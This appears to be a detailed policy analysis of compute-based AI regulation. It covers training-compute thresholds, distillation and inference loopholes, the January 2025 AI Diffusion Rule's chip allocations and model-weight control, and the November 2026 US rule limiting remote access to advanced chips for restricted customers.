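*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes two fixes. The law could cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The first option requires knowing how much compute was used to train the teacher. That is easy when one company trained both models. A start-up that trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's chatbot usually can't find out, and the rule would cover its model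 however small it was.

On the filter view, ordinary distillation is a minor problem, because the developer that trained the teacher model already has duties if it sells that model. This reasoning fails when the teacher is secret, which is also when regulators have the least information.

### Why the same 10^25 operations are worth more each year

As algorithms and data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of how much less vary enormously:

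- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a yearly reduction of 2 to 6 times, based on a 2024 study.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed falls several times a year, "possibly even ten times or more".
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at the figure in its title.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that needs 10^25 operations today.

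| Yearly reduction | Time until 10^24 is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 months | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 12 months | 10^23 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for models that reached each level of a capability index with less training compute than any model before them. It fitted a trend to each level and averaged the trends using subjective weights. The result describes how quickly followers catch up with levels that others have already reached. Followers may have learned from the leaders' outputs, and the compute behind those outputs is not counted in the followers' totals, so part of the 60-fold rate may come from distillation rather than better algorithms.

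*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress by comparing models that had similar training compute but were released at different times. Gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. This range is too wide to give regulators much help in deciding how fast to move a threshold.

Some of the measured progress in algorithms may depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the move from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more in larger training runs. The finding relies on extrapolation, but if it holds, a developer working far below the threshold gains less from new algorithms than the averages suggest.

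Growing training budgets are a reason to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, so a threshold of 10^25 covers more models each year. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must do so once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

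Both views can be right because they involve different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise with the frontier, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The reply that regulators can update the threshold is therefore incomplete until they specify its purpose. Erben and his colleagues choose the first purpose. *The Closing Window* adds that the second may eventually become impossible to achieve, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

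Laws also differ in how their thresholds can be updated. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, for a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Officials could update such a definition without choosing between raising and lowering a number, but they would have to test a model to know whether the law covered it.

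Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating the threshold is enough, because even an expert, well-staffed regulator would be adjusting a measure that tracks capability less and less well. But they concede that nobody has yet devised a better test based on a property of the model.

### Does every regime ignore inference?

Ansari wrote in September 2026 that every existing regime bases its obligations on training compute and that "none attaches an obligation to inference". The table behind this claim lists only the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary approach.

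The claim is too broad if inference means running a model for any purpose, because the EU counts synthetic data generation and California counts reinforcement learning, and both involve inference.

At least one developer has applied the EU method this way. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) calculates training compute with the Commission's hardware formula. During each stage of reinforcement learning, 32 Nvidia B200 chips ran a language model that scored the answers, and the report counts those chips for the full length of the stage. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train such a judge, but not the compute used to run it. Running the judge probably added little to the total. In the standard 90-day case, 32 H200s would perform about 9 × 10^22 operations, under 1% of the EU threshold, and the B200 is faster but not by enough to make the judge's share large.

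Ansari is right that neither the EU nor the states count the compute customers use for inference after deployment. The EU Act's preamble limits the count to methods meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The omission matters most in Ord's example, where a user gets frontier performance from a small model by running it for longer.

The table also leaves out the US order's separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, which applied even to clusters used only for inference.

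The line between training a model and using it may not last. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what would happen if deployed models kept learning as people used them. If every operation after release counted as training, almost any widely used model would eventually pass the threshold. If none did, a developer could release a model early and let it improve through use without adding to its training count.

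### Four proposed repairs

Each of the following proposals replaces or supplements the training total with another measurement.

| Proposal | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Count all compute | Operations spent on experiments, training and serving users |
| Combine training and inference compute | The training total, the compute per answer, and how much each adds to performance |
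| Put duties on use | Who sends requests to a model, how many, and for what |
| Put the threshold on the company | Yearly spending on AI research or compute |

A training count could cover all the compute used to develop a model, including the experiments that developers run before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. Counting experiments would therefore probably put the two models in the expected order, with GPT-5 above GPT-4.5.

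An experiment may contribute to several models or to none, so someone would have to decide how much of its compute to count toward each model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that companies do not always track the compute used for a model, and could claim that they spread it over several models or used much of it inefficiently. A wasteful developer could also pass the threshold with a mediocre model.

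Another version of the count would add the compute spent on answering users. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, which is 6.5 × 10^24 short of the EU threshold. It uses about 74 billion operations per token, so it would reach the threshold after roughly 88 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. At a billion answers a day, that would take about three months, without the model becoming any more capable. V3's weights are also free to download, so nobody could count all its answers.

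**Combining training and inference compute.** Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a weighted sum of logarithms:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and OOM means orders of magnitude (powers of ten). They call the formula imperfect and do not give values for a and b. The table below takes C_inf as the compute for one answer, sets a to 1, and varies b over the range Ord cites. It compares a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10^15 for each answer with one trained with 10^26 that uses an ordinary 10^12.

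| Weight on inference (b) | Smaller model, long computation | Larger model, ordinary computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.7 | 34.5 | 34.4 |
| 1.0 | 39.0 | 38.0 |

The smaller model has the lower score if b is 0.5 and the higher score if b is 1. The right value of b depends on the task and drops to zero once the gains level off. To find it, officials would have to test the model on many tasks with different compute budgets, and by then they would know what the model could do and have little need for the formula.

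*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* instead proposes converting inference compute above a model's normal level into an equivalent amount of training compute. For example, suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses 10^11 per request, and someone runs it with 10^15. The paper treats the excess as worth a factor of 100 in training, so the model counts as 10^26. (It calls the excess three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) The paper acknowledges that enforcement would be difficult for maths and coding, where hundreds of models are large enough to matter.

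Both formulas share a problem that Ord identified. A training threshold applies to the model itself, whereas inference compute depends on how somebody uses it. The same model would be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Regulators could use the highest inference setting that the developer offers, but that would not bind anyone who downloads the weights and chooses a higher one.

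Ansari lists 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating as Ansari on five. The ratings concern whether the technology exists, and Ansari is much less optimistic about whether it would stop a determined opponent. None of the 20 is adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into a model.

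Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of inference, as banks do with their clients. This would be harder than checking training customers, who are few and rent many chips for months. Inference arrives as many small requests, often sent by software, and a customer can split them between accounts. Checking what the requests are for also means reading them, which raises privacy problems that counting training operations does not. These checks would miss models that run on a customer's own computer, because no cloud company is involved.

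Supporters of training thresholds can also support such duties. Regulators could still use the threshold to decide which models to monitor in use. Ansari recommends something close to this, with training compute as a first screen.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on the company, applying the law to developers that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Such a law could cover risks that do not belong to any single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by employees. It would cover OpenAI even if its newest model took less compute than the last one, and OpenAI could not avoid the rule by distilling a large model into a small one.

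Officials would need to define AI research spending and decide how to treat affiliates, cloud credits and chips that a company buys in one year and uses for five. Accountants already deal with similar questions, and audited figures are easier to check than a count of operations. A spending threshold would go out of date, though lawmakers could adjust it for prices and growth. American state laws already use a test for companies, but it measures revenue and works alongside the threshold of 10^26 operations.

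The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss a capable model from a company that spends little. By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek spent between $23 million and $55 million on compute to develop V3, far below the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that Ball and Ramakrishnan associate with frontier systems. DeepSeek's other projects might have taken it over a spending threshold, but a smaller laboratory using the same published methods could stay under it. A law could keep a training-compute threshold as a second trigger for such companies. This is compatible with Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, since they want to reduce the role of model-based rules, not eliminate them.

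## Both metrics in one export rule: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

US export law has combined a chip rating with a training-compute threshold once, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule limited the quantity of advanced chips most countries could import, measured in total processing performance (TPP). It also restricted exports of the largest closed AI models, measured by training compute.

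The earlier chip controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from China and other countries of concern. This rule dealt with large quantities going everywhere else. A hostile government can get a frontier model by training one on a large cluster in a third country or by obtaining the weights (parameters) of someone else's model. The rule's chip limits addressed the first route and its training-compute threshold the second.

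### Who could buy how many chips

The rule required a licence to send any chip in paragraph 3A090.a, or a computer containing one, to any country. Officials then treated three groups of countries differently:

- Companies based in 18 close partners of the United States, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying without a licence once they had certified how they would use the chips.
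- Applications for China, the other countries in Country Group D:5 and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.
- Every other country, from Poland to India, fell into a middle group with limits on quantity.

A buyer in the middle group had three ways to get chips. Each calendar year it could receive chips with a combined rating of up to 26.9 million under an exception for small orders, provided that the seller shipped directly to the buyer and notified BIS. For a larger order, the seller had to apply for a licence. Officials would presume approval until the chips allocated to that country for 2025 to 2027 reached a combined rating of 790 million, and would refuse applications after that. A company planning a large data centre could instead apply to become a "validated end user". If it passed a security review, it got a separate, larger allowance in each country where it built.

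The table converts these limits into H100s, and then into operations for a 90-day run at 35% utilisation, the standard case used earlier.

| Limit in the middle group | TPP | H100s | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Country allocation after security assurances from its government | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
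| Validated company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Validated company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 8.6 × 10^26 |

BIS seems to have set these limits as numbers of H100 chips. Each allowance for a validated company is exactly 15,825 times a round number, from 40,000 to 320,000, and 15,825 is almost the H100's rating of 15,832. The country allocation and the small-order limit equal about 50,000 and 1,700 H100s on the same basis.

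Large cloud companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for a different status that let them build anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. They could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the partner countries and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's country allocation.

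Validated companies' chips did not count towards that allocation, so the 790 million limit applied only to other buyers. BIS wanted a wide gap between the two groups to give data-centre owners a reason to accept the security conditions.

### Is 790 million TPP the size of a training run?

A country that filled its allocation of 50,000 H100s and used every chip to train one model would reach 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for model weights, in about 67 days. It could train such a model roughly once every 90 days, with some time to spare. This suggests that officials may have started from 10^26 and worked back to the number of chips.

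BIS did not give that reasoning. It derived the allowances for validated companies from a study of the clusters needed to train the largest models, and set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind. It gave no derivation for the country allocation. It said that buyers would be able to develop any model short of the frontier, without specifying a training time, utilisation rate or number of operations. The match is a calculation that depends on the assumed utilisation, training time and number format. At 20% utilisation for 60 days, 50,000 H100s complete half a run of 10^26 operations. At 60% utilisation for 120 days with 8-bit numbers, they complete about six such runs.

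The company allowances indicate officials' estimates of the size of the leading clusters. If each allowance lags the frontier by a year, the figure for early 2026 implies a leading cluster of about 120,000 H100s in early 2025, and the figure for early 2027 implies one of 320,000 in early 2026. The second estimate was a good forecast, since by McGuire's account the largest data centre operating in late 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same rating as H100s.

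The country allocation stayed at 50,000 H100s over the three years, while validated companies' allowances grew eightfold. By 2027, all of a country's unvalidated buyers together would have had less than a sixth of what one validated company could install there. The promise that these buyers could develop anything short of the frontier would have become harder to keep each year.

Over a full year at 35% utilisation, the same 50,000 H100s perform about 5.4 × 10^26 operations.

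### The line for model weights

The other part of the rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of training data. Under that wording, a developer could arguably have excluded the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

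Officials would review applications to send such weights to companies based in the middle group with a presumption of denial. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could receive the weights without a licence almost anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, provided they met security conditions for storing them.

BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, models trained with less compute were already stored on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, at or above the threshold, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

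The line could move up as open models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If N is that number,

effective line = the larger of 10^26 and N

If a company publishes the weights of a model as capable as a closed one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can be exported freely. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weaker weights when they could download stronger ones.

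N is hard to determine because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability depends on the developer. One developer might need 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that another, with better methods, could train with 8 × 10^25. If N is the second figure, the threshold stays at 10^26. An exporter could classify its own model, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to classify it.

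Published weights were exempt at any size. A company could also privately train an open model further without the result being controlled, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher. With N at 3 × 10^26, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

### Where the two parts met

Whether the weight control covered a foreign model depended partly on the chip list. If a developer outside the United States used more than 10^26 operations to train a closed model on chips in 3A090 or related entries, the weights were subject to US export rules. A company in Brazil that trained such a model on imported H100s would have needed American permission to send it to a customer in Argentina. BIS justified this on the grounds that nobody could train at that scale without advanced chips, most of which depend on American technology.

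That is not quite true, because a developer could do it with 248,000 H20s, which fall outside 3A090. The foreign rule would not have applied to a closed model that a company trained abroad on H20s or on chips made without American technology.

The certification that buyers in the partner countries had to sign connected the two parts more directly. In it, they promised not to rent anyone based outside the partner countries enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had until then advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The certification could still limit such sales because the promise was a condition of receiving the chips.

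A customer could still have trained such a model by renting capacity for 6 × 10^25 operations from each of two compute providers, because neither would have supplied enough to break its promise.

BIS added a warning sign to its compliance guidance for cloud companies inside the United States. A company that helped the American subsidiary of, for example, an Indian firm to train a model above the threshold should ask whether the customer meant to send the weights to India. The company could share responsibility if the customer did so without a licence.

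### What the combination closed and what it left open

The rule's chip controls made it harder to assemble a large cluster in a third country. Before the rule, a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary could buy chips as a local company in a country where no licence was required, and BIS cited public reporting that Chinese firms had done this. Under a worldwide licence requirement, officials would at least have seen the buyer's name and the quantity for every large order outside the partner countries.

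The rule's controls on model weights covered the transfer of trained models, which chip controls cannot prevent. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company that receives the file needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

A licence requirement does not stop people from stealing model weights, however. BIS dealt with theft through the security conditions for weights stored abroad, but companies did not have to meet the main ones until January 2026. The conditions did not apply to weights that developers kept at home, where most frontier models were.

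The two tests applied to different things, as five imaginary deals with a company based in India show.

| What the American company supplies | Chip test | Weight test |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 H100s, to recommend products to shoppers | Refused, above the country allocation | Not relevant |
| 248,000 H20s, enough for a run of 10^26 | No licence needed | Not relevant |
| A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, to run on servers the buyer already owns | Not relevant | Presumption of denial |
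| A closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations | Not relevant | No licence needed |
| An open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Not relevant | No licence needed |

Officials therefore could not use a pass on one test to predict the result of the other. The rule also inherited the flaws of the chip rating, as the H20 row shows, because its quantity limits applied only to chips already in paragraph 3A090.a.

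The rule left a different gap for models just below the threshold. The Indian company could have imported the model in the fourth row and trained it further with 2 × 10^25 operations, which takes about 7,400 H100s for 90 days. This would have brought the model's total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. American rules would have restricted what the company did with the resulting model, but only after the company had it.

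BIS deliberately exempted open models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits to small firms, translators and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption created an odd incentive to publish models, because a developer needed no permission to put a large model on a public website for anyone in the world, including the Chinese military, but would probably be refused permission to sell the same model to one bank in India.

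The rule left inference largely outside both tests. BIS imposed no new limits on using a model over the internet and presented this as a strength, because customers everywhere could benefit from a frontier model while its developer kept the safeguards in place. But a company in the middle group could also run a model on its own machines. It could import the weights of a closed model trained with 10^25 operations, buy 1,700 H100s under the small-order exception, and give the model about 27 times the usual inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, the model would then perform as well on some tasks as one trained at the 10^26 threshold.

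The quantity limits also did not account for memory, so an H200 counted the same as an H100. Officials were already aware of the issue. In the same rule, they changed the review of NAC notifications, which cover less powerful chips bound for China, to consider whether a chip's memory bandwidth exceeds 1,000 GB/s and whether the buyer will combine the chips in a cluster.

### The objections, and how well they hold up

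BIS defended the rule as narrow, saying it would "address only the starkest risks". It also argued that slowing the spread of each generation of models would give governments time to understand the risks and prepare safeguards. A three-year schedule of allowances would let companies plan.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue and stood to lose sales, called the claim that the rule was narrow "simply incorrect". It said the rule covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, whatever their use. That is exaggerated for consumer products, because BIS had extended an existing exception for chips not meant for data centres to almost every country outside D:5 and Macau. The complaint was more justified for older data-centre chips, since even an A100 from 2020 counted towards the limits, though it used up less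 of them than the newest model.

It objected most strongly to giving every country in the middle group the same allocation. India would have had one H100 for about every 29,000 people and Luxembourg one for every 13. A government worried only about training has no reason to consider population, because a cluster of 50,000 H100s can train the same model in either country. But buyers also use these chips to run models, and the need for that grows with the number of users. BIS applied a limit designed for training to chips used for both purposes. It would have pointed India to the validated companies, each of which could eventually have installed 320,000 H100s there.

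The association thought the validated route made things worse by leaving the market to a few large cloud companies. It also warned that one of them could use up a country's allocation, and that companies would rush to apply for more chips than they needed to block competitors. BIS had guarded against speculative applications by asking for purchase orders and limiting most licences to a year, but neither measure would stop a large company with a real order for 50,000 chips.

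Two of the association's other complaints have at least partial answers in the rule:

- It said the allocations made no allowance for replacing chips that fail. BIS had said that failed, lost or resold chips would stop counting.
- It said that unfinished chips would count again and again as they moved between factories, because officials presumed that advanced wafers belonged in 3A090.a. BIS had created an exception for manufacturing and kept those shipments out of the country totals. The association replied that the exception left out repair and refurbishment, which is right, but much less serious.

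It also called the small-order limit outdated, because some members' products had nearly quadrupled their TPP in two years. The limit of 26.9 million TPP allows about 1,700 H100s, or about 425 chips that are four times as fast. Either order can do the same amount of arithmetic, but a buyer held to that total falls behind those whose clusters are growing.

Poland and Czechia were among the NATO allies in the middle group. The association counted more than twenty such allies, but the rule's list leaves out 19 of the alliance's 32 members. BIS chose its partners for their safeguards against diversion and for industries that would use AI in ways that served shared interests, but it did not explain why particular allies did not meet these criteria. The association preferred the existing country groups, which exporters already know.

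The association predicted that the limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, naming Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses. Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese buyers in 2025 and 2026, so it would have struggled to take over these markets quickly. But the loss of trust might have lasted longer than the shortage, because governments that learn Washington can limit their supply of chips have a reason to switch suppliers when they can.

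The association doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system. BIS had forecast 800 extra submissions, which seems low for a requirement that covered every country.

The strongest evidence for the chip part of the rule is how buyers responded to the controls on China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered the top ten importers of AI chips as those controls tightened. Much of that capacity served Chinese companies, which could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in these countries. The rule's country allocations would have limited this capacity, but by restricting every other buyer in those countries too.

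Chip makers, who don't sell models, gave less attention to the 10^26 threshold. Like other thresholds based on training compute, it had the weakness that a better model can use less training compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 probably did compared with GPT-4.5.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and Morrison Foerster says American allies had protested too. The government promised a replacement but gave no date.

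After the announcement, the allocations and the weight control stayed in the regulations for eighteen months, but officials declined to enforce them. Exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, because some provisions repeated older guidance that BIS had not withdrawn. According to National Law Review, BIS also declined in that period to enforce the limits on models, which would have hindered renting computing power to China.

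The formal end came on 19 November 2026, in the rule that put a limit on what data centres can offer to restricted customers. Holland & Knight lists what BIS removed:

- the worldwide licence requirement for chips
- entry 4E091 and the rule that extended it to models trained abroad
- the small-order exception and the exception for partner countries
- the authorisation for validated data centres

The country allocations ended with the worldwide license requirement because they only set how officials judged applications under it. BIS kept the exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS did not replace the control on model weights, so no entry on the control list now depends on the amount of compute used to train a model.

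## The November 2026 rule: adding up the chips a data centre offers

Under "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", the rule that formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips that a data centre outside the United States offers to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre that gives those companies more than 12 million TPP in total. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have added up the TPP of the chips that a buyer or a country imported.

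The rule came out during a scandal over one such provider, Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Malaysia to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

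### Earlier limits on clusters and customers

US rules had limited groups of chips before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule covers parts for Chinese supercomputers that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many at 32 bits. Multiplying either speed by its bit length, as the chip rating does, gives 6.4 million TPP, a little over half the new limit.

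In practice, a cluster can have a somewhat higher combined rating before it counts as a supercomputer, because many AI chips are relatively slow at 32-bit calculations. For H20s, the supercomputer threshold is between 6.4 million and 10.7 million TPP, depending on which of the chip's two 32-bit speeds officials use. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that Tencent had probably crossed it with H20s, though the evidence, described earlier, was suggestive but incomplete. The rule covered machines in China, so it did not apply to a Chinese company that rented the same chips in Malaysia.

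A control introduced in November 2023 is based on the customer instead. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, explains that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever the company is located. This covers a ByteDance subsidiary that buys chips for its own building in Singapore, but it was much less clear whether it covered a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them to ByteDance.

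BIS had touched on that question in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for military or weapons purposes on behalf of companies from D:5 countries. It also advised them to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. At 700 watts each, 10 megawatts would power about 14,000 H200s, not counting cooling, which is far more than the 760 or so that now require a licence.

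The May 2026 guidance also let the rentals continue. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips for now, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

### What needs a licence now

A data centre's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of the controlled chips in the relevant group. The rule covers chips in entry 3A090, including the less powerful ones in paragraph "b", and the computers that contain them. BIS did not state the limit as a quantity of hardware, but National Law Review calculated how much of each product would exceed it.

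| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Five racks would fit in a single room. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence, but that allowance covered everything the buyer imported, while the new limit covers only what companies from D:5 or Macau can use.

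An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between "linked" data centres, because BIS adds them up. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose an operator offers a Chinese customer 300 H200s at each of three sites. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, and together they provide 14.2 million. If the sites are linked, the operator is over the limit.

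The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre bought its chips for Japanese customers and later rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its permission even if the operator took no part in importing the chips. US export rules usually don't cover foreign-made products with only small amounts of American content, but Morrison Foerster reports that this exemption does not apply here.

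No licence exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS can also notify a company that specified goods need a licence, as it did for the H20 in 2025.

The restricted countries in Country Group D:5 include Cambodia, Iraq and Nicaragua as well as the large rivals, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit therefore applies to a Cambodian bank as it does to Alibaba.

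The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the buyer will use them. BIS considers these countries likely places for chips to be diverted. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, to whom, and the TPP. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for preapproved companies.

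### The customer's customer

A Chinese company could try to avoid a limit on the chips it rents by having someone else rent them. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble therefore includes cases where the data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. The preamble calls the models "SI models" because the government has referred to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026.

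The last of those cases brings some inference under the rule. The Diffusion Rule put no new limit on using a model over the internet. Suppose a Dutch company rents 2,000 H200s in Malaysia and sets aside half of them to run a chatbot for a Chinese bank. Under the new rule, the data centre is providing 15.8 million TPP on the bank's behalf, so the data centre's chip supplier needs a licence even though the bank never uses the chips directly.

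The calculation becomes much harder if the chatbot serves the bank and hundreds of other customers on the same chips, because the processors handle many conversations at once and the bank's share changes every minute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and may have to rewrite their contracts to get the information.

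A supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the restricted use, which under the export rules includes being aware that it is highly probable. BIS has made it difficult for a supplier to claim ignorance:

- The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS.
- The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company cannot escape through a spin-off or restructuring.
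- If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
- The supplier must tell the buyer that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission.

These duties fall on sellers because BIS has far more influence over Nvidia and the companies that build servers than over a data centre in Johor. But a seller sees only what its buyer chooses to disclose, and would have difficulty telling a false customer list from an accurate one.

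### The exemption for recommendation systems

A data centre may provide any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system" without the supplier needing a licence, as long as the supplier reports it to BIS. According to WilmerHale, the rule defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

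The distinction depends on how the chips are used, because the same chips can run both recommendation and text generation. A company that claims the exemption for 20,000 H200s could use them to train a language model over a weekend. That would break the rule, but BIS would have to detect it.

The newsletter ChinaTalk uses DayOne to show how much could depend on this. DayOne runs the two largest data centres with Chinese tenants in Johor and earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the customer is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Recommending videos is the core of that business. Chris McGuire told the newsletter that if officials read the exemption broadly, it could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

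### What 12 million TPP can do

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. In the standard case of 90 days at 35% utilisation, chips with that rating perform

750,000 × 10^12 × 2,721,600 ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 operations

and in a full year about 8.3 × 10^24. A customer exactly at the limit would therefore need more than 14 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about 12 years to reach the American states' 10^26. It could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, at 3.5 × 10^24, in about five months. The cluster DeepSeek actually used would have been 2.7 times the limit.

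The one-year total is below the EU threshold only under ordinary assumptions. It would be 1.4 × 10^25 with 60% utilisation and 1.7 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed.

The limit applies to capacity, regardless of how long the chips are rented. A data centre that rents 758 H200s to a Chinese company for one day exceeds the limit, although the chips perform only about 2.3 × 10^22 operations in that time, less than a hundredth of what training V3 took. If it rents the company 757 for ten years, it stays under the limit, even though the chips perform 8.3 × 10^25 operations, about eight times the EU threshold.

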